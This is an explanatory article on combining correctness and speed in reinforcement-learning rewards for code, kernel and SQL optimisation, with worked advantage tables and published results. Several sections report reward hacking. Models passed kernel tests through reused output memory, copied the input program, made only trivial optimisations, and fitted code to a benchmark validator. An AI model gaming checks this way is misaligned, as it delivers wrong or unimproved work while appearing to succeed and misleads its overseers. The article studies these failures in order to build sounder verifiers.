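# Keeping speed-optimised code correct: reward gates and equivalence checks in reinforcement learning

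## Why a learner paid for speed produces wrong code

Program optimisation means changing a program so that it gives the same results in less time. Compilers and database engines do part of this work automatically, and specialists do much of the rest by hand. Researchers now train language models to do it, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, software runs and scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Code suits this method because a machine can check and time an answer without a human judge.

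Most reinforcement learning on code has rewarded correctness alone, and that does not make the code fast. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on competitive-programming problems. Afterwards, 43.5 per cent of its single attempts were correct, but only 18.0 per cent were both correct and in the fastest half of human solutions. Adding a reward for speed, the obvious remedy, can endanger correctness. When the same researchers rewarded speed alone, the model ended up producing no correct programs.

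### The training loop

The model in training goes by the name *policy*, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for producing outputs. A *rollout* is one output of the policy, here one candidate program or query. The *reference* is the original program or query whose results the candidate must reproduce, and the *verifier* is the procedure that decides whether the candidate counts as correct. One training step runs like this:

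1. The training software picks a task and writes it into a prompt, for instance a slow program with an instruction to make it faster.
2. The policy produces a group of rollouts for that one prompt, often sixteen.
3. The software compiles and runs each rollout. The verifier checks the results, and a clock measures how long the program took.
4. A reward rule turns those measurements into one score per rollout.
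5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the better-scoring rollouts become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

Most of the work on speed uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Better" in step 5 means better than the other rollouts for the same prompt. The *group-relative advantage* of a rollout is, in its simplest form, its score minus the group's mean score:

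Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

If four rollouts score 0, 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 1 and the advantages are −1, −1, 0 and +2. The update makes the last rollout more likely and the two failures less likely. It does not reinforce the rollout that scored 1, even if that program was correct. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but Chambon and colleagues do not.

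The score is the only information about a rollout's quality that the update uses. In the runs by Chambon and colleagues, training repeated each of about 1,000 problems roughly thirty times with sixteen rollouts each time, for nearly 500 attempts per problem. If one attempt in a hundred is wrong but passes because of a gap in the problem's tests, the policy will produce several such attempts during training, and each one that scores above its group's mean makes the next more likely.

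### Three tasks

A competitive programming problem consists of a written statement, limits on time and memory, and hidden tests. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), which introduced PIE, a widely used collection of slow and fast program pairs, contains a small example. A program adds up the integers from 1 to n−1 in a loop, so its running time grows with n. The formula n(n−1)/2 gives the same sum in constant time. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) give the policy slow C++ programs from PIE and ask for faster versions, so the slow program is the reference. Chambon and colleagues supply only the problem statement. They use the tests' expected outputs in place of a reference program and judge speed against past human submissions.

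A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation on a GPU, the type of processor that handles most AI computation. Fast kernels are hard to write, even for experts. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks in which a model must replace operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with faster custom code. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version builds the full diagonal matrix, nearly all of it zeros, and then does a general matrix multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a kernel that skips the construction and multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry. This cuts the number of multiplications from N²M to NM for matrices of N by N and N by M, and the kernel ran 13 times faster. A more recent system, *KernelZero* (2026), reached a speedup of 13.59 times on the same operation.

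Two SQL database queries can return the same rows but differ enormously in running time. *SPA* (Huang and Miao, 2026) starts with a query that finds web orders shipped from more than one warehouse. The original query joined the sales table to itself, pairing every two lines of the same order that named different warehouses, and ran for over 15 minutes. GPT-5.4 rewrote it to group the lines by order and count the distinct warehouses in each group, which cut the running time to 0.53 seconds. Two existing systems that rewrite queries by fixed rules had found no rule to apply.

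### How speed and correctness come apart

All of these improvements save time by leaving out work. They are correct because that work was redundant for every possible input. A diagonal matrix, for example, has zeros off the diagonal whatever values are on it. Wrong code can also save time by leaving out work that was redundant only for the test inputs.

Suppose a task asks for a faster sorting program, but every list in the test data is already in order. A program that returns its input unchanged passes the tests and runs faster than any real sort. This example uses the reward rule from Ramasubramanian and colleagues, in which wrong code scores zero and correct code scores its speedup over the reference. The table shows the arithmetic for an invented group of four rollouts.

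| Rollout | Speedup | Advantage when all test lists are sorted | Advantage after adding one unsorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine sort, slightly improved | 1.2 | −11.85 | +0.65 |
| Copy of the reference | 1.0 | −12.05 | +0.45 |
| Program that crashes | none | −13.05 | −0.55 |
| Program that returns its input | 50 | +36.95 | −0.55 |

With the weak test, the update discourages the one real improvement in the group almost as strongly as it discourages the crash. The fault lies in the verifier, which passed a wrong program, and not in the reward rule, which already gives no reward for wrong code. Adding a single test list reverses the outcome. Capping the speed score does not fully fix this. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps the speedup at 3, but with that cap and the weak test, the real improvement would still come out at −0.1 and the fake sort at +1.7.

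*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by selection, describes how GenProg, a system for repairing faulty code, handled a sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list is never out of order. The experiment did not reward speed, but a speed reward would have further favoured this shortcut, because returning an empty list is also fast.

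Code can be at most fully correct, but its speedup has no upper limit. *InferenceBench* (2026), a benchmark where AI agents tune the software that serves a language model, uses an unbounded speedup as its main score. Some agents raised the measured speed without preserving what the server was supposed to compute.

A finite check covers only the inputs it contains. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, compare each kernel with the PyTorch original on five random inputs. A rewrite of the warehouse query could count the lines in each order instead of the distinct warehouses, which is less work for the database. It would return the right rows on any test database in which no order has two lines from the same warehouse, but the wrong rows on most real databases.

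How much harm a verifier does by passing some wrong programs depends on what the policy writes before training. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that, before any training on the task, 74.4 per cent of the rewrites produced by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, were wrong, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. At those rates, a verifier that passed only 3 per cent of wrong programs would let through slightly more of them than there were real improvements. Not all of those wrong programs would be fast, and a stronger model would start from a better mix, but the verifier still has little room for error.

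Speed and correctness can also conflict when the model isn't exploiting any loophole, because faster algorithms are harder to get right. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a model, rewarding each for passing every test below a certain input size. Copies trained on large inputs wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory on such inputs than copies trained only on small ones. But they gave more wrong answers on hard problems, and the share of problems solved barely changed. The trade-off appeared when problems neared the limit of the model's ability, which happened on hard problems for a 32-billion-parameter model and already on medium ones for a 7-billion-parameter model.

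### Three kinds of failure

The summation formula from PIE can introduce an honest bug that the check misses. In C++ with ordinary 32-bit integers, the product n(n−1) overflows once n passes about 46,300, although the sum still fits until n is about 65,500. Between those values, the slow loop is right but the fast formula, computed in the obvious way, is wrong. Tests that use only small n would miss this. Human programmers make such mistakes too. Chambon and colleagues reran old competition submissions, generated 430,215 additional correctness tests, and found evidence that some submissions recorded as correct were wrong. Passing wrong code is called a *false accept*, and failing correct code is called a *false reject*.

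A **reward hack** is output that scores well by exploiting a gap in the evaluation, without doing the task. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found such a gap while training a model to write GPU kernels. The test software ran the reference first, and the candidate could then be given the same memory for its output, with the right answers still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result therefore passed. Running the candidate first closed the gap. Reward hacks are not rare. Liu and colleagues examined kernels from AutoTriton, a released model whose training had already included a rule against fake kernels, and classed about 10 per cent of its kernels for the simplest KernelBench tasks as hacks.

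Baronio and colleagues saw frequent reward hacking in a small model and much less in a larger one, and the group-relative advantage explains why. If fifteen honest attempts fail and one hack gets a positive reward, the hack is the only rollout above the group's mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives it an advantage of nearly 4, however small its reward was.

The line between a bug and a hack is blurred. A kernel that fills half its output may contain an ordinary indexing mistake, but if the verifier lets it pass, the update will reinforce the mistake, and with enough repetition it becomes a habit. The line between hacking and legitimate specialisation is also blurred. KernelBench states the exact input sizes for each task, so a kernel that works only for those sizes is within the rules. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) describes a coding agent that studied how the benchmark's validator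 exercised a program and then fitted the source code to those conditions. The paper treats such cases one by one, but it offers a useful test: a real optimisation should keep most of its benefit when the hidden data is replaced with equivalent data.

**A learner can produce a correct program that is no faster.** In the table above, the copy of the reference earned a positive advantage even with the better test, because half its group had failed. Ramasubramanian and colleagues saw the same behaviour in full-scale training. Under GRPO, their model soon passed the tests more than 98 per cent of the time by reproducing the program it had received. On held-out problems, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged 0.98 times the original speed. Liu and colleagues describe a milder form, which they call lazy optimization, in which the model speeds up a trivial step and leaves alone the part that takes most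 of the time. AutoTriton beat the PyTorch version on 30.6 per cent of the middle tier of KernelBench tasks, but by at least a fifth on only 9.2 per cent. In SQL, a rewritten query can look quite different and still lead the database to execute exactly the same plan.

Some researchers, including Baronio and colleagues, count copying as a reward hack because the task they set was to write a new kernel. More tests will expose the fake sort, but copying needs a different remedy, because a copy's outputs are correct and no comparison of outputs can reject it.

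### What a builder has to decide

The first choice in setting up such training is how to combine correctness and speed into one score. The table used a *gate*, a rule that gives no reward for speed until the verifier accepts the candidate, but other rules are in use and some of them reward wrong code. A strict gate often gives every rollout in a group the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The builder must therefore also design a reward that the model can still learn from.

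The builder next has to design the verifier. This means choosing test inputs and deciding how closely a candidate's output must match the reference, or else finding out whether it is feasible to prove the two programs equivalent. Matching outputs do not show that the candidate did the work itself, so that requires separate checks. The builder also has to protect the timing measurements from noise and from interference by the code being timed. Before training starts, and again while it runs, the builder should test the whole gate for false accepts and false rejects. All this checking uses machine time that could go to training, so the budget may limit how much of it a project can keep.

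## Combining correctness and speed in one reward

Each rollout is checked by the verifier and timed, but the training algorithm takes a single score. Let c be 1 if the verifier accepts the program and 0 if it rejects it, and let q be a speed score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the fastest. The formula that combines c and q determines how training rewards wrong code that is fast and correct code that is slow.

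### Five reward rules

A *speed-only reward* ignores the verifier:

r = q

An *additive blend* is a weighted sum, in which λ is the weight on correctness, often one half:

r = λc + (1 − λ)q

*Multitask training* scores each group of rollouts on a single measurement, using r = c for some groups and r = q for others, and trains the policy on all of them.

A *two-gate reward* checks correctness first and considers speed only if the program passes:

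r = q if c = 1, and r = −1 if c = 0

A *collapsed reward* merges the two requirements into one pass mark. If b is the speed score that a program has to reach, then

r = 1 if c = 1 and q ≥ b, and r = −1 otherwise

Two-gate and collapsed rewards are both gates, but a two-gate reward scores slow correct code above wrong code, while a collapsed reward gives both the same score.

Suppose a group has four rollouts: one correct and slow, one correct and fast, one wrong and very fast, and one wrong and slow. The table gives each rollout's group-relative advantage, with λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5.

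| Reward | c = 1, q = 0.2 | c = 1, q = 0.8 | c = 0, q = 1.0 | c = 0, q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Additive blend | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Multitask, averaged over both scorings | +0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two-gate | +0.45 | +1.05 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Collapsed | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the speed-only reward, the fast wrong program gets the largest advantage. The blend gives it an advantage of zero, so the update doesn't discourage it. Multitask training gives the same advantages as the blend on average, because subtracting a mean is linear. Both gates give the fast wrong program the same negative advantage as the slow wrong one.

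With equal weights, a blend never ranks a wrong program above a correct one, since a wrong program can earn at most 0.5 and a correct one earns at least that. With λ at one third, a wrong program outranks a correct one whenever its speed score is more than 0.5 higher. Groups with no correct program, which are common on hard problems, cause more serious trouble. Since c is zero for every rollout in such a group, the blend reduces to (1 − λ)q, and training teaches the model to write faster wrong programs. A larger λ weakens this effect without removing it, but makes no difference in implementations that divide by the group's standard deviation, because the factor 1 − λ cancels out. Under either gate, every rollout in such a group scores −1 and the update is zero.

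### A controlled comparison

Chambon and colleagues trained models with all five rules on the same problems and for the same number of steps. They started with 12,275 competition problems from DeepMind's Code Contests collection and kept 2,723 after cleaning. They then selected the 1,302 problems whose correct human solutions varied enough in running time to make a speed reward meaningful, using 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. Besides the extra correctness tests, they generated 352,740 tests with large inputs to distinguish fast programs from slow ones.

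Their main model was Qwen 2.5 7B, which they first fine-tuned on worked reasoning examples. They then trained it for 10,000 steps with each reward. They repeated the more promising runs on Qwen 2.5 32B and on CWM, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta. The model wrote each program in one attempt, with no feedback from running it.

The speed requirement took one of two forms. Under the *human ranking*, the software ranked the program's running time on each large test against those of past human solutions, from 0 for the fastest position to 100 for the slowest. A program passed if its average position across all the large tests was 30 or lower. Under the *time limit*, the software kept only the large tests on which human solutions averaged less than two seconds, and allowed the program half a second on each. A program passed if it ran over on no more than a tenth of them. For the gated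 rewards, a program counted as correct if it passed every correctness test and gave no wrong output on a large test. Running out of time on a large test counted only against its speed.

The results use pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. An attempt succeeds at p100 if it is correct, and at p30 if it also ranks among the fastest 30 per cent of human solutions to the problem. The p50 and p10 measures set that cut-off at 50 and 10 per cent. When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, Qwen 2.5 7B reached 43.5 per cent at p100 and 7.7 per cent at p30 with the original tests, and 46.9 and 9.3 per cent with the improved tests. The table shows the results when they also rewarded speed, using the pass-or-fail version of each speed score.

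| Reward | Human ranking, p100 | Human ranking, p30 | Time limit, p100 | Time limit, p30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multitask | 30.3 | 13.6 | 38.0 | 12.5 |
| Additive blend | 35.8 | 15.1 | 39.1 | 13.7 |
| Two-gate | 47.6 | 17.8 | 45.7 | 14.9 |
| Collapsed | 46.2 | 19.1 | 46.9 | 17.4 |

The speed-only result is unsurprising because a program that does nothing runs faster than almost any correct one. The model did learn something about speed from the blend, since its p30 scores are well above the 9.3 of correctness training. But it lost 8 to 11 points of correctness, and the gated rewards beat the blend on both measures. Multitask training did slightly worse than the blend. Chambon and colleagues suspect this is because each of the blend's advantages takes both goals into account.

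Repeated runs on this model show that two single runs have to differ by about 2 points at p100, or 1.6 at p30, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Gating's advantage over blending at p100 is several times larger. The gap between the two gates is below these thresholds under the human ranking, but under the time limit the collapsed reward leads by 2.5 points at p30, enough to make chance unlikely. CWM showed the same order at p30, where the collapsed reward scored 30.9 against 29.1 for the two-gate reward under the human ranking, and 30.1 against 28.7 under the time limit. The collapsed reward therefore probably produces somewhat faster code.

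Blending did much less harm on CWM than on the smaller model, where the blend scored 10 points below the collapsed reward. On CWM with the human ranking, the blend scored 68.3 at p100 and 31.0 at p30, and the collapsed reward scored 70.2 and 30.9. CWM solves about 70 per cent of the test problems at the first attempt, so it should produce fewer groups with no correct program, where a blend does the most harm. This may explain the difference between the models, but the experiment did not isolate the effect. Even on CWM, the blend gave no clear gain in speed to make up for the lost correctness.

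### Binary and graded speed scores

In these experiments, a graded reward worked worse than a pass mark, even though it distinguishes a slightly faster program from a much faster one. The next table compares versions of the two-gate reward on Qwen 2.5 7B under the human ranking. Wrong code always scores −1, and only the reward for correct code changes.

| Reward for correct code | p100 | p30 | p10 |
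|---|---|---|---|
| 0 if slower than the bar, 1 if faster | 47.6 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| 0 to 1 in ten steps | 47.1 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| 0 to 1, continuous | 47.6 | 12.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.33 to 1, continuous | 47.1 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 to 1, continuous | 46.4 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

Chambon and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing noise, the small variation in a program's measured speed from one run to the next. A continuous reward passes all of this variation on to the update, even when two programs are equally good. A reward with ten steps hides some of it, and a reward with a single threshold hides all of it except for programs whose speed is close to the threshold.

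But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because narrowing the range from 0–1 to 0.5–1 shrinks the noise and the speed signal by the same factor, and the results still got worse. The size of the incentive matters too. Suppose a correct program improves from the middle of the human ranking to the edge of the fastest 30 per cent, raising its speed score from 0.5 to 0.7. Its reward increases by 0.2 under the continuous 0–1 version, 0.1 under the 0.5–1 version, 1 under the binary two-gate version and 2 under the collapsed version. Under a graded reward, ordinary correct code already receives most of the maximum reward, so training behaves much as it would if speed did not count. The 0.5–1 version reached 10.4 at p30, barely above the 9.3 from rewarding correctness alone with the improved tests.

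The same researchers also tried a graded version of the collapsed reward, in which the reward for correct code ranges from −1 for the slowest to 1 for the fastest. This doubles the increase in reward for each step up in speed. Under the human ranking, it came close to the binary version at p30, scoring 18.6 against 19.1. Under the time limit, where the speed score was the share of tests finished in time, it fell behind, scoring 13.6 against 17.4.

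With a binary bar at 30 per cent, a program in the fastest tenth earns exactly as much as one that only just passes. Even so, models trained with binary rewards did not simply stop at the bar, as they had the best p10 scores in the table above. However, a binary bar leaves more groups with identical scores, a problem that the next section discusses.

### Where to set the speed bar

How well a collapsed reward works depends on how its bar is defined. Chambon and colleagues compared many bars on Qwen 2.5 7B and sorted them by when speed enters: in the choice of tests before the program runs, in the time limit while it runs, or in a ranking afterwards.

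Ranking gave the best results and was the easiest to adjust. As the threshold tightened from the 80th to the 50th to the 30th percentile of the human ranking, the p30 score rose from 11.7 to 18.4 to 19.1. The p100 score stayed at 46.2, so the tighter thresholds did not reduce this model's correctness. However, ranking requires a set of timed human solutions for every problem, and the target reflects the habits of the people who wrote them.

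Fixed time limits need no such stock, but the results were sensitive to the limit chosen. When the researchers applied a half-second limit to every large test, the model reached 17.5 at p30, compared with only 10.6 under a two-second limit. The choice of tests mattered as much as the limit. Keeping the tests that humans finish in under two seconds led to the 17.4 in the first results table, while keeping only those that humans finish in under a tenth of a second led to 9.2, about the same as no speed reward. A half-second limit does not reward faster code when typical solutions already finish in a fifth of that time.

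Bars that set a separate limit for each test, at some percentile of the human running times on that test, failed badly. After 5,000 steps, models trained with them scored between 31.0 and 35.5 at p100, while comparable runs with other bars scored 40.9 and 42.9. This happened because different algorithms suit different inputs, so the fastest human solution on one test may be slow on another. Limits set separately for each test can therefore form a standard that no single human program meets. Under a collapsed reward, nearly every correct program then counts as a failure.

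The researchers tried to fix this by choosing a set of strong human solutions and setting the time limit for each test to the time the slowest of them took. When the set contained the best 80 per cent of solutions, the model scored 45.0 at p100 and 17.7 at p30. With only the best 20 per cent, p100 fell to 39.2 and p30 to 16.4, so the stricter standard reduced correctness without improving speed.

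A model might score well only because the evaluation resembles its training reward. To check for this, Chambon and colleagues scored every trained model under 60 speed criteria. The model trained with the ranking bar at the 50th percentile came within one point of the best score on 58 of them, and the one trained with the two-second test filter did so on 52. The model trained with limits from the best 80 per cent of human solutions did so on only 16, so its good p30 score had depended partly on the choice of criterion.

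Training a model for every candidate bar would take a lot of compute, so they first screened the bars with a simulation. It applies the reward rule to human solutions of known quality instead of the model's output and plots their pass rate against their quality. With a useful rule, the curve climbs steadily. It stays near zero if almost no solutions pass and is high from the start if almost all do. Across their training runs on the 7-billion-parameter model, the p30 score after training tended to be lower the further this curve was from a straight diagonal, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The simulation does not predict how training will unfold, but it can rule out bad bars with little compute.

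### Correctness losses under a gate

With a gate, fast but incorrect code earns no reward. The model may still end up worse at writing correct code than it would have been without a speed reward, as the results for Qwen 2.5 32B show. The last column comes from LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming problems, on which the researchers set no time limit.

| Training of Qwen 2.5 32B | p100 | p30 | LiveCodeBench, correct |
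|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 54.8 | 9.4 | 52.7 |
| Correctness only, improved tests | 60.0 | 14.2 | 51.9 |
| Collapsed, time limit | 48.2 | 19.2 | 45.6 |
| Collapsed, human ranking | 55.7 | 24.2 | 49.1 |
| Two-gate in ten steps, human ranking | 59.6 | 21.8 | 52.4 |

The collapsed reward with human ranking lost 4.3 points of correctness compared with the second row, which is the fair comparison because it was trained with the improved tests. There appears to be no loss against the original-test baseline. The time-limit version lost 11.8 points compared with the second row. The two-gate reward lost almost no correctness and kept most of the gain in speed. The pattern is the same on LiveCodeBench, although differences of three points there are within the uncertainty for a test set of that size.

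The four-rollout example suggests why. A collapsed reward gives slow correct code an advantage of −0.5, the same as wrong code. If the model can write only slow solutions to a problem, every rollout scores −1, and the reward doesn't help the model learn to solve it reliably. If one fast solution turns up, the update makes the slow correct solutions less likely, along with the wrong ones. With a two-gate reward, the model still learns to solve such problems.

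The loss did not occur on every model. On CWM, the collapsed reward with human ranking scored 70.2 at p100 against 71.5 for the improved-test baseline, and on Qwen 2.5 7B it scored 46.2 against 46.9. Both gaps are within the noise. CWM also did not give up hard problems to write faster solutions to easy ones. On the hardest third of difficulty labels it scored 50.6 at p100, slightly above the 49.5 of the original-test baseline. It is unclear why the loss was larger on Qwen 2.5 32B than on the other two models, and a builder cannot assume that a new model will avoid it.

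Another result looks at first like a gate losing correctness. Chambon and colleagues tried the most obvious speed reward, one based on a program's average running time in seconds, d. Their main text describes it as a payment to correct solutions only, but the formula in their appendix is

r = c + m − 1, where m = 1 − d/10

for running times of up to ten seconds. A correct program that takes ten seconds gets 0. A wrong program that stops immediately gets almost 0 as well. This is the 50/50 blend on a different scale, and its results resemble a mild case of blending: 43.1 at p100 and 10.9 at p30, against 46.9 and 9.3 for correctness training on the same tests. The lost correctness is evidence against blending and not against gates.

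Seconds are also a poor unit for a speed reward. The original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so doubling a program's speed raises its reward by only 0.004. A logarithmic version added about 0.1 to the reward for each halving of the running time but did no better overall, scoring 42.5 at p100 and 11.1 at p30. Both versions also give a program that takes 0.1 seconds the same speed reward whether human solutions take half as long or fifty times as long.

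### Rewards based on speedup

When the task is to rewrite an existing program, there may be no human ranking, but the candidate can always be compared with the existing program, called the reference. Most rewards for such tasks therefore use the speedup S, the reference's running time divided by the candidate's. Three published rewards all give wrong code zero and give correct code a higher reward as S rises, but they create quite different incentives.

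Ramasubramanian and colleagues use the speedup itself as the reward, with no separate term for correctness. A copy of the input program therefore gets a reward of about 1, depending on timing noise. Liu and colleagues add a fixed reward of 1 for correctness and cap the speedup S at 3, so a correct GPU kernel gets 1 + min(S, 3). They cap the speedup because a rare timing error could otherwise produce an enormous reward, and because today's models seldom achieve a genuine speedup of more than three times.

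The third reward comes from the company Makora, where Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, passed the same sum of 1 and the speedup through a logistic curve, which flattens out towards 1. They first subtract a shift of 1.8, so a correct kernel earns

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(S − 0.8))

Their S measures the kernel against TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler, which is a harder opponent than ordinary PyTorch.

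A hypothetical policy can either make a safe rewrite with no speedup or attempt a riskier one that doubles the speed if it works and produces wrong code if it fails. The risky attempt earns more reward on average only if its success rate exceeds the break-even rate in the last column of the table, which is the reward at S = 1 divided by the reward at S = 2.

| Reward | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 3 | Success rate needed for S = 2 |
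|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasubramanian and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 4 | 67% |
| Tehrani and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 72% |

These rates are hard to reach for a model that is still learning. A policy that rarely writes a correct and faster program earns more on average by copying the input. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' model settled on copying under both GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others. The researchers solved this by changing how training turns the reward into advantages, without changing the reward itself. The best of 1,024 attempts then averaged a 7.7-fold speedup.

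By contrast, a collapsed reward with a speedup threshold of 1.5 would give the copy the same score as a failure, so any chance of success would make the risky attempt worthwhile. A binary two-gate reward with the same threshold would give −1, 0 and 1 for wrong, slow and fast code, and the risky attempt would need to succeed half the time to match the copy's expected score.

A cap raises the break-even success rate for large speedups. Under the formula Liu and colleagues use, a rewrite that runs ten times faster must succeed half the time to match a safe one, compared with only 18 per cent of the time without the cap. The cap protects against timing errors but also weakens the incentive to look for a much better algorithm.

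The lazy optimization that Liu and colleagues observed fits this arithmetic. A correct kernel with no speedup earned 2, and one that was a fifth faster earned 2.2. During training, the share of kernels that at least matched PyTorch kept rising, but the share that beat it by a fifth levelled off after about 100 steps. The researchers first suspected unstable training. Stabilising it smoothed the curve without raising its ceiling, so they changed the reward. They added a *profiling ratio*, the fraction of total GPU time spent in the kernels that the model wrote:

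r = C + C × min(S, 3) + C × PR

Here C stands for correctness. In one lazy solution, the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014 per cent of the running time, because PyTorch still did nearly all the work. In a better solution to the same task, the model's kernels accounted for 86 per cent. The new term adds almost nothing to the reward in the first case and 0.86 in the second.

Although the formula rewards time spent in the model's own kernel, it mostly prevents the model from gaining reward by making that kernel slower. A slower kernel raises the profiling ratio but lowers the speedup, and the speedup falls by more than the ratio rises as long as the work left to PyTorch takes less time than the whole reference did. However, a kernel already beyond the cap can lose some speed without losing any speedup reward. Liu and colleagues combined the new term with a filter that discarded most rollouts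 with a low profiling ratio. Together, these changes substantially raised the share of kernels that beat PyTorch by a fifth. Their 8-billion-parameter model reached 20.0 per cent on the middle tier of KernelBench, up from 5.6 per cent before reinforcement learning.

The Makora reward is weighted towards correctness, so even an extremely slow correct kernel earns 0.31 of a possible 1. After training with this reward, GPT-5's share of correct kernels on 264 problems rose from 43.7 to 77.0 per cent. Its average speed relative to TorchInductor rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, which is still slower than the compiler. The share of problems on which it beat the compiler rose from 14.8 to 21.8 per cent, but the share of correct kernels that beat the compiler fell from about 34 to 28 per cent.

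Tehrani and colleagues say the gain in speed was modest because the trained model solved harder problems, where large speedups are rarer, and because the shift of 1.8 did not put much weight on speed. A shift of 3 would cut the reward for a kernel that only matches the compiler from 0.55 to 0.27, and the break-even rate for doubling the speed would fall from 72 to 54 per cent. It would also make the early reward for a merely correct kernel much smaller, which matters when the model rarely produces a correct kernel.

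### An additive reward that withholds speed credit

An additive formula need not pay for wrong code. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to improve Python solutions to LeetCode problems over several rounds. In each round the model receives a solution with its measured running time and memory use, and writes a better one. The reward is a sum of three parts:

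r = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × efficiency

The format part is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and −1 if it does not. The correctness part also takes into account whether the program the model received already worked. Repairing a failing program scores 1, keeping a working program correct scores 0.5, leaving a failing program broken scores −0.5, and breaking a working one scores −1. The efficiency part is the relative saving in time or memory, passed through a hyperbolic tangent to keep it between −1 and 1. According to an implementation note, this part is zero whenever the new program fails the tests, so correctness acts as a gate on the efficiency reward even though the formula looks like a blend.

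Suppose the model receives a working program and answers in the right format. Returning the program unchanged earns 0.45, and halving its running time earns 0.59. Breaking it earns −0.3, however fast the broken version is. A correct program that runs ten times slower earns 0.15, which is clearly worse than returning the original but much better than breaking it. Once the program is about three times slower, slowing it further barely reduces the reward.

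On 300 test problems, the trained model failed 38.33 per cent of the time after repeated rounds of improvement, compared with 72 per cent for the original model. The share of its solutions that were faster than every human solution rose from 0.67 to 8 per cent. But the share slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent. Du and colleagues attribute this to the wider exploration that reinforcement learning encourages.

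The model solved more problems, including harder ones, but that explains only a little of the increase. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model that solved almost the same share of the problems, was slower than every human on only 0.67 per cent of them. The reward is a likelier explanation, because a very slow correct answer scores well above a failure, so training reinforces it in any group where most of the rollouts fail. A two-gate reward has the same property. The gate protects correctness, but discouraging the slowest correct code would require a speed bar or a harsher penalty.

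### Which form suits which task

The best way to choose between the two gates is to consider how much a slow correct answer is worth. When a model writes programs from a problem statement, a slow correct program still solves the problem, and a two-gate reward preserves the incentive to find one. Results on Qwen 2.5 32B suggest that the two-gate reward is also safer when a loss of correctness would be unacceptable. It makes sense to start with the binary version, because on Qwen 2.5 7B the graded versions produced slower code that was no more correct.

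When a model rewrites a kernel or a database query, the original is always available as a fallback, so a correct rewrite that is no faster has no practical value. A collapsed reward gives it no credit, which also removes the incentive to copy the original. This is an inference from how the reward is calculated, because Chambon and colleagues compared the reward forms only on programs written from scratch. A collapsed reward also needs a threshold that the model can sometimes meet. If only one rollout in a thousand passes, the scores in a group of sixteen will almost always be identical.

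Rewards based on speedup suit tasks with no human solutions to rank against and no obvious speed threshold. They need a cap or a flattening curve if timing errors are possible, and the reward for merely matching the reference should be small compared with the reward for a real improvement. The case for an additive blend that rewards incorrect code is weak. In its best result, on a model that was already correct most of the time, it matched the speed of a collapsed reward, but correctness was about 2 points lower.

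## Making a gated reward learnable

A strict gate protects correctness, but when every rollout in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the model gets no training signal from the problems it most needs to learn to solve. Most remedies either extract more signal from the same reward or add smaller rewards for partial progress.

### Groups with no signal

If each rollout independently passes the gate with probability p, the probability that all n rollouts in a group fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

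| Chance that one rollout passes | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |

Groups in which every rollout passes also have zero advantages, but they are rare while the model is weak. Chambon and colleagues found that binary rewards for correct and fast code gave zero advantage to around 40 to 50 per cent of groups at the start of a run on Qwen 2.5 7B.

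Not all of that loss comes from the speed requirement. When the reward was for correctness on the original tests, training the 7-billion-parameter model still skipped 25 per cent of batches because they had zero advantage. The improved tests raised that share by 3 percentage points, and the collapsed reward with human ranking raised it by another 4. On the stronger CWM, the speed requirement reduced the number of skipped batches by a tenth. CWM solves many problems on every attempt, so a correctness reward provides no training signal on them, but a speed requirement still can because the correct solutions differ in speed.

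A requirement that is too strict can stall training. Chambon and colleagues stopped halfway through their runs with separate time limits for each test, because so many groups had zero advantage that training had become too slow. Even a well-chosen requirement can delay learning. After 1,000 steps, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 46.1 per cent of problems under the collapsed reward with human ranking and 49.2 per cent under a correctness reward on the original tests, but the collapsed reward had caught up by step 10,000.

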